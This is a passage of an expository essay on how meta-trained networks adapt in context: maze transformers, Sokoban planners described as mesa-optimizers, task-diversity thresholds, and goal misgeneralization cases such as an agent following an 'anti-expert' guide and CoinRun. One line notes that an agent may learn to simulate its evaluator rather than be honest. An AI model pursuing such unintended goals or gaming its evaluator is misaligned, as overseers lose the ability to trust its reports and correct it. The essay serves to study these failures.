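Fang and Rajan's transformer has three layers. It reads each step of the record as one unit, or token, that holds the state, action, next state and reward. A final token, the query, holds only the current state, and the network's choice of action comes from this token. Each place in a maze appears as a list of ten numbers. Neighboring places have similar lists, but the lists are new in every maze, so the network can't recognize a place from training.

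One set of mazes is made up of open 5-by-5 grids with a reward on one square. The other is made up of branching trees with the reward at the end of a branch, where the network can move to the left child, the right child or the parent, or stay put. The training trees had some branches missing, while the test tree was complete, with seven layers and 127 places. All the records came from a mostly random walk, so the experiments cover how the network uses experience but not how it gathers it.

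In the grids, the network came close to the maximum return once the record contained a single reward, even from squares at least six steps from that reward. In the trees, it needed a few rewards. Fang and Rajan also gave it grid records that showed only a roundabout route to the reward. The network took the shortest route in over 60% of runs, often across squares that didn't appear in the record. Random choices would produce the shortest route 2% of the time.

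For comparison, Fang and Rajan trained two versions of Q-learning, a standard model-free method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. One version stored its estimates in a table and the other used a neural network. Both replayed the transformer's records until their estimates settled, and both did worse than the transformer. Fang and Rajan expected this because the transformer had already trained on many similar mazes, while the Q-learners had no earlier training.

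In the tree, after a record of 800 steps, the Q-learning table did about as well as the transformer from places visited before a reward, but worse from places visited only after the last reward. Q-learning passes value backward along recorded moves, so a place the explorer reached only while walking away from the reward receives none. The transformer seems to have learned in training that it can reverse a move.

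### Looking for values

Fang and Rajan first checked whether the transformer works like a model-free learner. They used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict some quantity from a network's internal activity. The quantity here was the value of the current place,

$$V(s)=\gamma^{d(s,g)}$$

where d(s, g) is the number of moves from place s to the reward g, and γ is between 0 and 1. A learner could find the reward by always moving to a place with a higher value.

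In the grids, the probe recovered these values well, but it did even better when Fang and Rajan replaced the number of moves with straight-line distance. The two measures differ because the network can't move diagonally. For example, a square two columns and two rows from the reward is four moves away, but only about 2.8 units away in a straight line. The activity therefore seems to encode positions in space, from which a probe can also estimate values.

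In the trees, the probe recovered values only within two or three moves of the reward. It worked well with γ = 0.4, but at that discount the value falls to 0.16 two moves away and 0.004 six moves away. That signal is too flat to guide a route that can take 12 moves.

These results make ordinary value-based learning unlikely but don't rule it out, because a simple probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. A probe can also find information that the network never uses. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) examines this gap in language-model agents.

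### Looking for a route

A planner that works out a route at the moment of choice needs information about the places along the way, whether it works forward from its current position, works backward from the goal, or joins up short stretches.

Fang and Rajan looked for this information in two ways. They first measured how strongly the network's preference for the best action depended on each recorded step. Steps near the current place and near the reward mattered most, and steps in between had little or no influence. They then blocked the query from reading any token about a given place, one layer at a time. The network still chose correctly when the blocked places were in the middle of the route.

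They concluded that the network doesn't plan a path at decision time, and contrasted this with earlier claims of planning that relied on behavioral evidence. They still had to explain how it finds the reward without a useful gradient of values or a planned route.

### A bearing in the grid, tags in the tree

In the grids, the network appears to build a map and use it to find the direction of the reward. Its activity for different squares is jumbled at first but comes to match the layout of the grid as the record grows, although the network was not trained to do this. By the second layer, probes could recover both the coordinates of the current square and the direction of the reward. This was also the only layer where blocking tokens about places near the current square or the reward hurt performance. Fang and Rajan infer that the network compares the two positions in this layer, then moves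 in the resulting direction.

This would explain the shortcuts. A bearing works across unvisited squares if nothing blocks the path, and no training grid had obstacles. Adding a wall would be a good test, because a network that follows a bearing might keep pushing against it, while a planner whose record included the wall would go around it.

Trees require a different method. The best action is to move to the parent everywhere except at six places on the path from the root down to the reward, where the network has to go left or right. Fang and Rajan found that the network moves to the parent by default and uses its memory tokens to detect the exceptions.

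As the network processes the record, the tokens for steps along the path to the reward acquire something like a tag, which a probe can read. The probe's accuracy improves first for the tokens nearest to the reward and farthest from it, then for those in the middle, where the network has to combine more steps to work out that a place is on the path. Each token also comes to encode the reverse of its recorded move. For example, if the explorer went up from a left child, the token encodes that the way back down is left.

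By the last layer, the query needs only the tokens that involve its current place. The output didn't change when Fang and Rajan restricted the query's attention to those tokens. It also didn't change when they allowed attention only to tokens on the path to the reward, whether the recorded step led toward the reward or away from it. The output got worse when they allowed attention only to tokens that involved the current place but were off the path.

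When the network chooses, it looks up a result that it already computed from the raw record and stored with the original experience. It had to compute the result because the maze was new, so the answer wasn't in its weights, and because no single step in the record shows whether it lies on the way to the reward. Fang and Rajan call storing the result this way caching, and they found a similar pattern in the grids, where memory tokens come to hold coordinates and directions as well as the steps.

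### Work done before the question

The network's design determines when this work can happen. Write m_t for the contents of memory token t, q for the contents of the query, and ℓ for the layer. Each layer F_ℓ computes

$$m_t^{(\ell)}=F_\ell\left(m_1^{(\ell-1)},\ldots,m_t^{(\ell-1)}\right),\qquad q^{(\ell)}=F_\ell\left(m_1^{(\ell-1)},\ldots,m_T^{(\ell-1)},\,q^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

where T is the length of the record. The current place enters only the second equation. The memory tokens therefore have the same contents wherever the network is standing, and one pass over the record can serve every later choice. This is amortization on a small scale. Training pays once for a method that works in many mazes, and reading the record pays once for results that work from many places in one maze.

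Fang and Rajan define decision time as the computation in the query token. Their tests are evidence against path planning there, but they don't rule it out in the memory tokens. Joining recorded steps into a path to the reward is part of planning, and the network does this before it receives its starting location. The network doesn't plan if planning means comparing alternatives at the moment of choice, but it does more than retrieve an answer prepared during training.

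Results stored in this way can go out of date. A memory token can't attend to later tokens, so if the reward moved, the existing tags would still mark the path to its old location, and the network would have to override them with newer evidence. The reward stayed put in each of Fang and Rajan's mazes, so this problem didn't arise. A devaluation test could expose the same weakness. If the network kept following old tags to a reward that had lost its value, its behavior would resemble a habit, even though it had formed within a single record and without any change to the weights.

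### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

Other networks do seem to work out a route while they act. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It has no built-in planner and learns by model-free reinforcement learning.

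*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts such a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions look like routes on the board.

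The routes change before the player follows them. In some examples, the network extended a route forward from a box and backward from a target, or replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the team held the player still for five steps, the predictions improved during the wait, as expected if the network was using the time to refine a plan.

To test whether the routes affect behavior, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the network's activity to represent the long route, and counted a success if the network solved the level that way. For the player's route, this worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random alterations of similar size. For a box's route, it worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32%. Fang and Rajan did not run a comparable test of whether rewriting a tag changes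 the network's course, so the causal evidence is stronger for Sokoban.

Bush and colleagues used small, specially made levels, while Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested difficult standard ones in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. Altering the network's representation of a box's direction changed the player's action to match in 49% of cases. This rose to 82% when the team tried every alternative direction and ignored those that would obviously trap the box. After the team stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

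The player sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, although every step reduces the reward. This seems to give the network time to compute. When the team gave the network six extra steps of computation before its first move, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

Taufeeque and colleagues did not find that the network compares whole plans and selects the highest-valued one, though they had low confidence in this negative result. A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), came closer to finding such a comparison. It identified 59 of the network's internal channels that hold planned movements. Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%.

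The connections between these channels show how the network builds a plan. Some connections extend a route one square at a time, from the boxes and from the targets. An obstacle produces a negative signal that travels back along the route and erases it, which lets an alternative develop. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. In one level, the team cut the connections responsible for this suppression, and both routes remained active.

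This is a crude comparison of alternatives, because the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length, as a proper estimate of reward would. The network still tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. The 2025 paper nevertheless presents the network as an actual mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned value function. Shah had objected that the bandit experiments offered almost no evidence of a search encoded in the weights. That evidence exists in Sokoban, and any remaining disagreement is about how good the evaluation has to be.

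But Sokoban doesn't involve in-context adaptation. The whole board is visible and the rules never change, so there is no hidden task to infer. The Sokoban network's memory holds a plan in progress, while AdA's memory has to hold what it has learned about the rules. The Sokoban results show that training on reward alone can produce a planner that nobody designed. They make it more plausible that AdA's transformer also contains one, but finding out would require examining the transformer itself.

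### Between retrieval and planning

The two readings divide the work between training and the moment of choice. These networks also do some of it in between.

| System | Fixed by training | Computed from experience before the choice | Computed at the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit table | Best action for each set of counts | Counts of wins and losses | Nothing beyond a lookup |
| Transformer in grids | How to build a map and follow a bearing | Positions of squares and the reward | Direction from the current square to the reward |
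| Transformer in trees | Default move and method of tagging | Tags along the path to the reward | Whether the current place has a tag |
| Sokoban network | How to extend, erase and select routes | Parts of the plan from earlier moves | Further changes to the plan |

"Retrieval" describes both the bandit table and the tree network, although the table's answer was stored before the task began and the tree network retrieves one it has just computed. "Planning" is no more precise. It best describes the Sokoban network's competing routes, but tagging a path in the tree involves some of the same steps.

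Fang and Rajan's results support the amortized reading's claims that training supplies the method and that choosing can be a simple lookup. They count against a version in which the network only recognizes a familiar task and runs the matching policy, because the map and the tags are new information about a new maze. The shortcuts are weaker evidence for the control reading than they seemed, since a bearing is enough to produce them. The Sokoban results support the control reading with a working example of alternatives competing inside a frozen network, but training built that process too, so they don't refute the amortized reading.

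The contrast between the two networks may also come partly from their designs. The three-layer transformer has only three rounds of computation to answer a query, though it can process hundreds of memory tokens in parallel when the record is long. The Sokoban network has nine rounds per move and can continue a plan from one move to the next. Fang and Rajan tried a six-layer version of the transformer on the trees, and its choices again depended mainly on steps near the current place and the reward. Extra depth alone didn't produce a planner, at least when the training answers came from someone who had already solved the maze.

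## Training on few tasks or many

In the 2020 forum argument over bandits, some participants distinguished a network that recognizes a task it can already do from one that learns a new task. Experimenters can test for the difference by training networks on different numbers of tasks and then giving each network a new task. A network that only recognizes tasks should treat the new task as if it were one from its training.

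### A prior with only two slopes

Suppose every task is a line through the origin, y = wx plus noise, and a learner must infer the slope w from examples. The learner's prior allows only two slopes, −1 and +1, with equal probability. The true slope is 0.5. Since 0.5 is closer to +1 than to −1, the evidence favors +1, and the learner becomes increasingly certain of this wrong answer as it sees more examples.

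Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, fits a slope to the examples while pulling the estimate slightly toward zero. With one unknown slope and noise of variance σ², its estimate is

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2+\sigma^2}$$

The table compares the two learners when σ² is 0.25 and every example happens to be x = 1, y = 0.5.

| Examples seen | Estimate with the two-slope prior | Estimate from ridge regression |
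|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Ridge regression is Bayesian inference too, because Bayes' rule gives this formula when the prior for the slope is a bell curve centered on zero with a variance of one. The two learners therefore update in the same way and differ only in which slopes their priors allow.

The narrow prior gives more accurate estimates on familiar tasks. If the true slope is +1 and the first example is x = 1, y = 1, the two-slope learner estimates the slope as 0.999 after that example, while ridge regression estimates it as 0.80.

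A longer list of slopes would hide the difference. A learner that allowed nine slopes, from −2 to +2 in steps of one half, would get a slope of 0.5 right. But if each task has eight unknown slopes instead of one, a list with the same spacing needs 9⁸ entries, or about 43 million. An experimenter can train on far fewer tasks than that and still tell whether the learner uses a list or a general method.

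### A threshold in linear regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment with a transformer in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew M tasks from a bell curve, each a list of eight slopes, and trained the network only on those tasks. Each training sequence contained 16 examples generated from one of the M tasks, with fresh inputs and noise. They trained the network to reduce its squared error in predicting each y from its x and the earlier examples.

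The team compared the network with two ideal predictors. The first knows the M training tasks and considers nothing else. Its estimate after k examples is

$$\hat{\mathbf w}^{\text{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,\mathbf w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(y_j-\mathbf w^{(i)\top}\mathbf x_j\right)^2\right)$$

This is a blend of the training tasks, in which a task counts for more if it fits the examples better. The second predictor is ridge regression, which allows every possible task:

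$$\hat{\mathbf w}^{\text{ridge}}=\left(\mathbf X^\top\mathbf X+\sigma^2\mathbf I\right)^{-1}\mathbf X^\top\mathbf y$$

Here X and y collect the inputs and targets seen so far, and I is the identity matrix.

The theorem about Bayes-optimal behavior favors the memorizing predictor. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, explain that training on a finite set of tasks amounts to drawing data from a Bayesian mixture of exactly those tasks, and that this mixture is the unique best predictor. A network will learn this predictor if its weights can represent it and training finds the weights that do.

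With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorizing predictor, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions shifted from the memorizing predictor toward ridge regression, and it did much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks.

Raventós and colleagues located a threshold in the number of training tasks by testing the effect of additional training. With up to 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), training on more sequences per task made the network memorize the tasks better, as one would expect. From 2¹⁵ tasks (32,768) onward, it made the network's predictions more like ridge regression. At 2¹⁵ tasks, the network had already seen each task about 3,900 times in the standard training run.

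Above the threshold, the network no longer reaches the lowest possible training error, because the memorizing predictor's would be lower. So at least one of Genewein and colleagues' two conditions must fail, and this failure allows the network to solve new tasks.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network might still store the list but with blurred entries. They gave the memorizing predictor a small bell curve around each training task and chose the width that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better. They also tested tasks halfway between two training tasks, where a list helps little. The network trained on 32 tasks failed there in the same way as the memorizing predictor, but the one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

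The threshold grew slowly with the difficulty of the problem, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 unknown slopes to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. The threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks for a smaller transformer, and making the transformer deeper or wider raised it. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also worsened performance.

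### Three stages in image classification

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had earlier found a similar change with images. They made thousands of tasks out of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffled the labels, so that pictures of a seven might all carry the label 2. The network received a sequence of labeled images from one task and had to label the next image.

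When trained on few tasks, the network memorized them. It recognized the scrambling from the first image and gave the right label, so further examples didn't help. With more tasks, it needed several examples to identify the task. Its accuracy then rose within a sequence, but only on tasks from training. With still more tasks, accuracy also rose on new scramblings of the digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. This required at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks and a large enough network.

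The middle stage is task inference in its strictest form, but the network's behavior looks like learning because its uncertainty falls and its performance improves as it receives more evidence. Tests on training tasks alone could not distinguish it from a network in the last stage.

The general method was less accurate on images other than digits. After 99 examples, a network trained on digits labeled the next image correctly 74% of the time for new scramblings of digits, 62% for clothing, and only 19% for CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs in ten categories. Gradient descent starting from scratch on the same examples reached 70%, 51% and 15%, so the frozen network learned faster than a standard algorithm on all three.

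Adding tasks was not enough by itself. Kirsch and colleagues found that the amount of memory available during a task predicted success better than the number of weights. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, classified only 25% of the digits correctly. Training on many tasks also tended to stall, sometimes for tens of thousands of steps, before the network suddenly improved. The team removed the stall by using one fixed arrangement of labels in part of every batch. This gave the network something easy to memorize first, and it still went on to learn the general method.

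### Why a network gives up a better training score

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the change as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The memorizing predictor has to store every training task, so it grows more complex with each one, while the general predictor stays the same size.

They trained transformers on linear regression, on a classification problem, and on predicting the color of the next ball from an urn. The urn problem extends the coin example from the first section. A general predictor counts the balls of each color. With eight colors, it gives a color that has appeared n times in t draws a probability of (n + 1)/(t + 8). A memorizing predictor instead infers which training urn the balls are coming from.

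Their model treats a trained network as a weighted mixture of the two predictors. The log odds in favor of memorizing, after N training steps on D tasks, are

$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average error is on the training tasks. The last term penalizes its greater complexity, which the team estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the model to the networks' predictions.

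Early in training, N is small and the penalty outweighs the accuracy term, so the network tends to use the general method. As N increases, the accuracy term grows relative to the penalty, and the network may begin to memorize. With a moderate number of tasks, a network can therefore learn to solve new tasks and later lose that ability in the same training run. With many tasks, the penalty is so large that training usually ends before the network begins to memorize.

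The model predicted the networks' outputs very well across 72 combinations of problem and network settings, each with 11 training runs. In linear regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average. It also accounts for the effect of size that Raventós and colleagues saw, since larger networks seem to have a smaller penalty for complexity, so they memorize more. But the measure of complexity is rough. In three classification settings, it did not account for how readily networks memorized a few items, and the team had to adjust it by hand. The predictions also cover only sequences from training tasks.

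Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues reject this conclusion because they found that such networks move toward both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, and toward the memorizing one faster. The two findings are compatible, since the earlier team based its conclusion on the distance to ridge regression, which shrank in both studies. But on the newer account, the threshold separates networks that have started to memorize from networks that may do so after much longer training. The exception is a list so dense that both predictors give nearly the same answers. Memorizing then brings almost no gain, and the general ability could last indefinitely.

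Whether a network recognizes tasks or learns them therefore depends on the stage of training, and can't be determined from its design or the number of training tasks alone.

### How widely the tasks are spread

Many tasks can still be very similar. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies how spread out the training tasks are instead of how many there are. Each linear task is a direction in space, or a point on a sphere. The training tasks come from a cap around one pole, and the test tasks lie around the opposite pole. Transformers failed on the test tasks when the cap was small and succeeded once it extended about 120 degrees from its center, whatever the number of dimensions. On a globe, a cap of that size centered on the North Pole would reach 30 degrees south of the equator and cover three quarters of the surface.

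*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyzes the same question mathematically. It measures diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks occupy, and shows that enough diversity lets a network generalize to regions that had zero probability under the training distribution. Diversity also speeds up training, because the network first learns what the tasks have in common and then learns their differences quickly.

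In both cases, the network generalizes to tasks that are, strictly speaking, outside its training distribution. But the new tasks on the sphere are still linear, so the results concern new examples of a familiar kind of task.

### Tasks with actions and rewards

A network that only predicts doesn't have to explore or plan ahead, so results from regression may not carry over to reinforcement learning, but the available evidence suggests a similar pattern there. *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that agents trained on a small set of video game levels overfit them badly, and needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on the training ones. AdA also did better on new tasks when its training pool was larger.

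The most direct test comes from Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (a different team from the one behind the two-step experiment). They generated abstract worlds with random rules for where each action leads and what reward it earns, designed so that random wandering rarely reaches the valuable states. Their network, OmniRL, learned these reinforcement-learning tasks by imitating the best action in each situation, much as Fang and Rajan's transformer did, rather than through reinforcement learning.

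OmniRL could learn worlds it had not seen in training if it was trained on at least 10,000 different ones, but with fewer it only recognized familiar worlds. But Wang, Shao and colleagues found that networks trained on more tasks took longer to adapt. The two-slope learner shows why this is likely, since a learner that allows fewer possibilities needs less evidence to choose between them. Very fast adaptation can therefore be a sign that a network is recognizing something familiar, which is a reason to be careful about treating speed as evidence of flexibility.

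The model in *Vintix* (2025) learned far fewer tasks, 87 in all, many of them in simulated robotics. It improved by trial and error on some new tasks, but could not yet handle those that differed significantly from its training. On one new task, picking objects from a bin, it did no better than chance.

In several of these experiments, the change occurred near 10,000 tasks, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. A "task" is a list of eight numbers in one experiment and a whole game level in another, and the threshold depends on the size of the network and the length of training. In the regression experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, networks trained on only 256 tasks still generalized after 100,000 steps.

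The kind of variety matters too. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a world in which an agent combines objects in the right order to make a goal object. They separately varied the floor plan, the objects and the structure of the recipe. More variety of any kind reduced the drop in success when the agent moved to a new set of tasks. Variety in the recipes was the only kind that also improved its later performance on the old set, which makes sense because only a new recipe requires a new order of steps.

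The agents in that study kept updating their weights, so their improvement isn't in-context adaptation. But the updates let the team measure how well the agents could still learn from further training, which experiments with frozen networks can't do. Over a series of ten task sets, agents that had trained on very diverse tasks became worse at learning new sets, even as they kept improving at old ones, because the variety had given them a policy that worked on many tasks but was hard to change.

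### Inference under a broader prior

Like Fang and Rajan's maze results, these experiments are evidence against one version of the amortized reading, in which a network only recognizes a training task and runs the matching policy. That version fits the transformer trained on 64 regression tasks and Kirsch and colleagues' networks in the middle stage. It doesn't fit a network that solves a regression task halfway between two it has seen, because the network didn't learn an answer for that task in training.

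Defenders of the amortized reading can reply that the network is still doing inference, under a broader prior. Ridge regression is the Bayesian solution when any list of slopes is possible. Raventós and colleagues call the network's behavior "non-Bayesian" only with respect to the tasks it trained on. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. A general predictor is optimal for the distribution that the training tasks came from, and a network biased toward simple solutions can reasonably adopt it after training on a finite sample of tasks.

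The reply is correct for regression, but it becomes untestable if its defenders can choose the prior after seeing what a network does, because almost any sensible behavior counts as inference under some prior. For the reply to be useful, they have to specify the prior in advance and predict that the network will make the errors that prior implies.

In regression it passes this test. The experimenters fixed the broader distribution before training, and the networks matched the best predictor for it. When Raventós and colleagues drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, networks above the threshold matched the best predictor for that distribution. We can also use the broader prior to predict where such a network should fail. Suppose the true rule is y = x² and the inputs are spread evenly around zero. The best straight line through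 the origin is flat, so a network that carries out ridge regression would predict values near zero, however many examples it was given. Nobody has written down the broader prior for AdA or a language model, so nobody can yet derive their errors.

A weaker but still substantial version of the amortized reading remains, in which training supplies a method and the network uses it to compute an answer that training did not contain. The method can be very simple. For a classification problem like the one Kirsch and colleagues used, Wurgaft and colleagues describe the general solution as a noisy form of copying, comparing the new item with the earlier ones and reusing the label of the most similar one. This rule works on entirely new tasks, and a short program could carry it out.

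So a network can cross the threshold without coming any closer to goal-directed control. Neither ridge regression nor copying compares the consequences of actions or depends on how much an outcome is worth. Solving unseen tasks is good evidence that a network isn't looking up stored solutions, but these experiments, unlike the devaluation tests, don't address whether it pursues anything.

### Varied environments and flexible animals

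Biologists and philosophers have a similar idea about animals. In *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith set out the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. By complexity he means variety in the conditions it faces.

A small calculation illustrates the reasoning. Food lies to the left in a fraction p of seasons and to the right in the others. An animal that always goes left finds food with probability p. An animal that follows a cue finds it with probability r, the cue's reliability, but pays a cost c for the senses and brain this requires. Flexible behavior pays when

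$$r-c>p$$

If food is on the left 90% of the time, an animal does better by always going left than by following a cue that is right 85% of the time. If food is equally likely on either side, the same cue is worth following even if doing so reduces the payoff by 0.3. Variety therefore favors flexibility, but only when the animal can observe something that reliably goes with the condition that matters. Meta-training likewise needs slopes that differ between tasks but stay the same within each task. If the slope changed within a task, the examples wouldn't help the model predict the next answer.

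The calculation closely parallels Kirsch and colleagues' stages, since in both a few tasks favor fixed answers and many favor a method that responds to the task at hand. But the reasons differ. In the calculation, the flexible animal wins because it finds more food. Above the regression threshold, ridge regression does worse on the training tasks than a complete list of them would, and the network learns it because the list is so complex. The term c mostly explains this switch, because it applies to the memorizer and grows with the number of tasks. In the animal case, c applies to the flexible individual instead.

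The analogy also fails because a regression network has no needs for its flexibility to serve. Food matters to an animal because the animal dies without it, and Godfrey-Smith's thesis is about organisms that have to keep themselves alive in a changeable world. The network's designers chose its error score, and after training nothing happens to the network if its predictions are wrong. Varied training can therefore produce flexible responses in a system with no stake in the outcome, so an argument from flexibility to agency that seems natural for animals doesn't carry over to networks.

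## An agent that follows a misleading guide

A training program can vary thousands of details but leave one constant, and a network may come to rely on that constant. DeepMind researchers found an example in an agent that had learned to copy a knowledgeable partner. When they gave it a partner that was always wrong, the agent copied that one too and kept losing points. The case is a good test of the common argument that such systems are tools because a trained network only carries out the objective its designers fixed in advance.

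### Learning from a partner

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that moves through a bumpy 3D landscape with obstacles and must visit colored spheres in a certain cyclic order, in either direction. The training program draws a new order at random for every episode and doesn't reveal it. The agent earns a point for the first sphere it enters, whichever it is, and another for each correct sphere after that. If it enters a wrong sphere, it loses a point and continues as if that sphere were its first. With five spheres, a blind guess at the order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

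During training, a scripted bot visits the spheres in the correct order. The bot vanishes and reappears at random times, so the agent gets more reward if it remembers the route. The agent's network is recurrent and receives its own past reward as an input, as in RL². The agent gets no reward for following the bot, but a separate training signal trains it to track the bot's position.

With its weights frozen, the agent could follow a guide through worlds it had never seen and repeat the route after the guide left. Each task had two equally good directions, and in 1,000 trials the agent completed cycles only in the direction the guide had shown. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe this in terms that match the amortized reading, writing that training embeds the logic for "approximately Bayes-optimal cultural transmission" in the weights.

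Agents that trained without a guide learned to avoid the spheres altogether. In small, empty worlds with four spheres, agents that trained with a guide eventually outgrew it. They tried out orders on their own, found the right one and then went round more efficiently than the bot. The team's best agent trained in worlds that grew harder as it improved, and it went on relying on the guide. The training program tracked this reliance with the measure

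$$\mathrm{CT}=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

where E is the guide's score and the A terms are the agent's scores with the guide present throughout, absent throughout, or present for the first half only. An independent agent scores about 0, one that follows but forgets scores about 0.75, and one that follows and remembers scores about 1. The program made the worlds harder when the measure rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75, which kept the guide useful.

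### The anti-expert

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues paired this agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 episodes with each kind of partner, in worlds with five spheres. The agent followed the anti-expert and did far worse than a player that moves at random. Moving at random or standing still usually earns 0 or 1. Under the scoring rules, an agent that follows a perfect guide into ten spheres scores 10 points. If it follows the anti-expert instead, it gains one point and loses nine, for a score of −8.

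The agent had the information to do better. If the anti-expert leads it through all five spheres, it gains a point at the first and loses one at each of the other four. Those four losses rule out 11 of the 12 possible orders, so a player that used them would know the right order from then on.

An earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), shows that the agent also repeats a wrong route after the guide has left. Yet the agent tolerates some random movement by the guide, even though the bots in training never moved at random. It could still work out and remember the route until random movements made up more than 30% of the guide's behavior.

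Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. A system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal, even though the feedback in training was correct. They contrast this with a plain loss of skill, which they saw when they turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming, in which designers reward the wrong thing and the system learns to do it.

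The same failure can occur when the only "training" is a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had two unknowns and included a question about the value of each before the answer. When the team then gave Gopher 6 + 2, its output was "What's 6?" The examples fitted both the rule "ask for whatever is missing" and the rule "ask something before answering".

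### Why the losses changed nothing

In the sphere worlds, collecting reward and following the partner required the same movements whenever the partner was present, so no training episode could favor one over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar problem with honesty. If training rewards whatever an evaluator approves, an agent may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator was right every time in training.

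Bayes' rule shows what a learner with this training should make of its losses. After n losses, the odds that the guide is bad are

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid n\text{ losses})}{P(\text{good}\mid n\text{ losses})}=\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}\times\left(\frac{P(\text{loss}\mid\text{bad})}{P(\text{loss}\mid\text{good})}\right)^{n}$$

Even with a good guide, the agent may blunder into the wrong sphere and lose. Suppose a loss is ten times as likely with a bad guide as with a good one. A learner that starts out giving bad guides a probability of one in a million reaches even odds that its guide is bad after six losses, and odds of 100 to 1 after eight. The reward for a right sphere equals the penalty for a wrong one, so following the guide also stops being worthwhile at even odds. If the starting probability is zero, no number of losses can raise it, as with the swapped transitions in the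 two-step task.

Bad guides had zero probability in training. A network that matched the Bayes-optimal policy for its training would therefore attribute its losses to its own mistakes and keep following the guide. If long runs of losses were also impossible in training, Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero, and the optimal policy after such a run would be undefined. The network's behavior would then depend on how it generalized, as Ortega and colleagues noted for histories that never occur in training.

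The amortized reading predicts that the agent may keep following the misleading guide. The agent kept following the guide even though its memory received the losses, which counts against a version of the control reading in which the agent uses its memory to pursue reward by whatever means work.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had deliberately produced a simpler case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, a player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the team moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

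The agent still picked up some coins on the way, but apparently by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and suggests that better dodging could explain the difference. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, the agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

The CoinRun agent had less chance to correct its mistake than the agent in the sphere worlds. Langosco and colleagues used networks without memory, and the game gives no reward until the player touches the coin, so nothing in a level could have shown the agent its mistake. The sphere agent had a memory and saw every loss, but within the episode it adapted to the guide's route.

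### The argument from the fixed training objective

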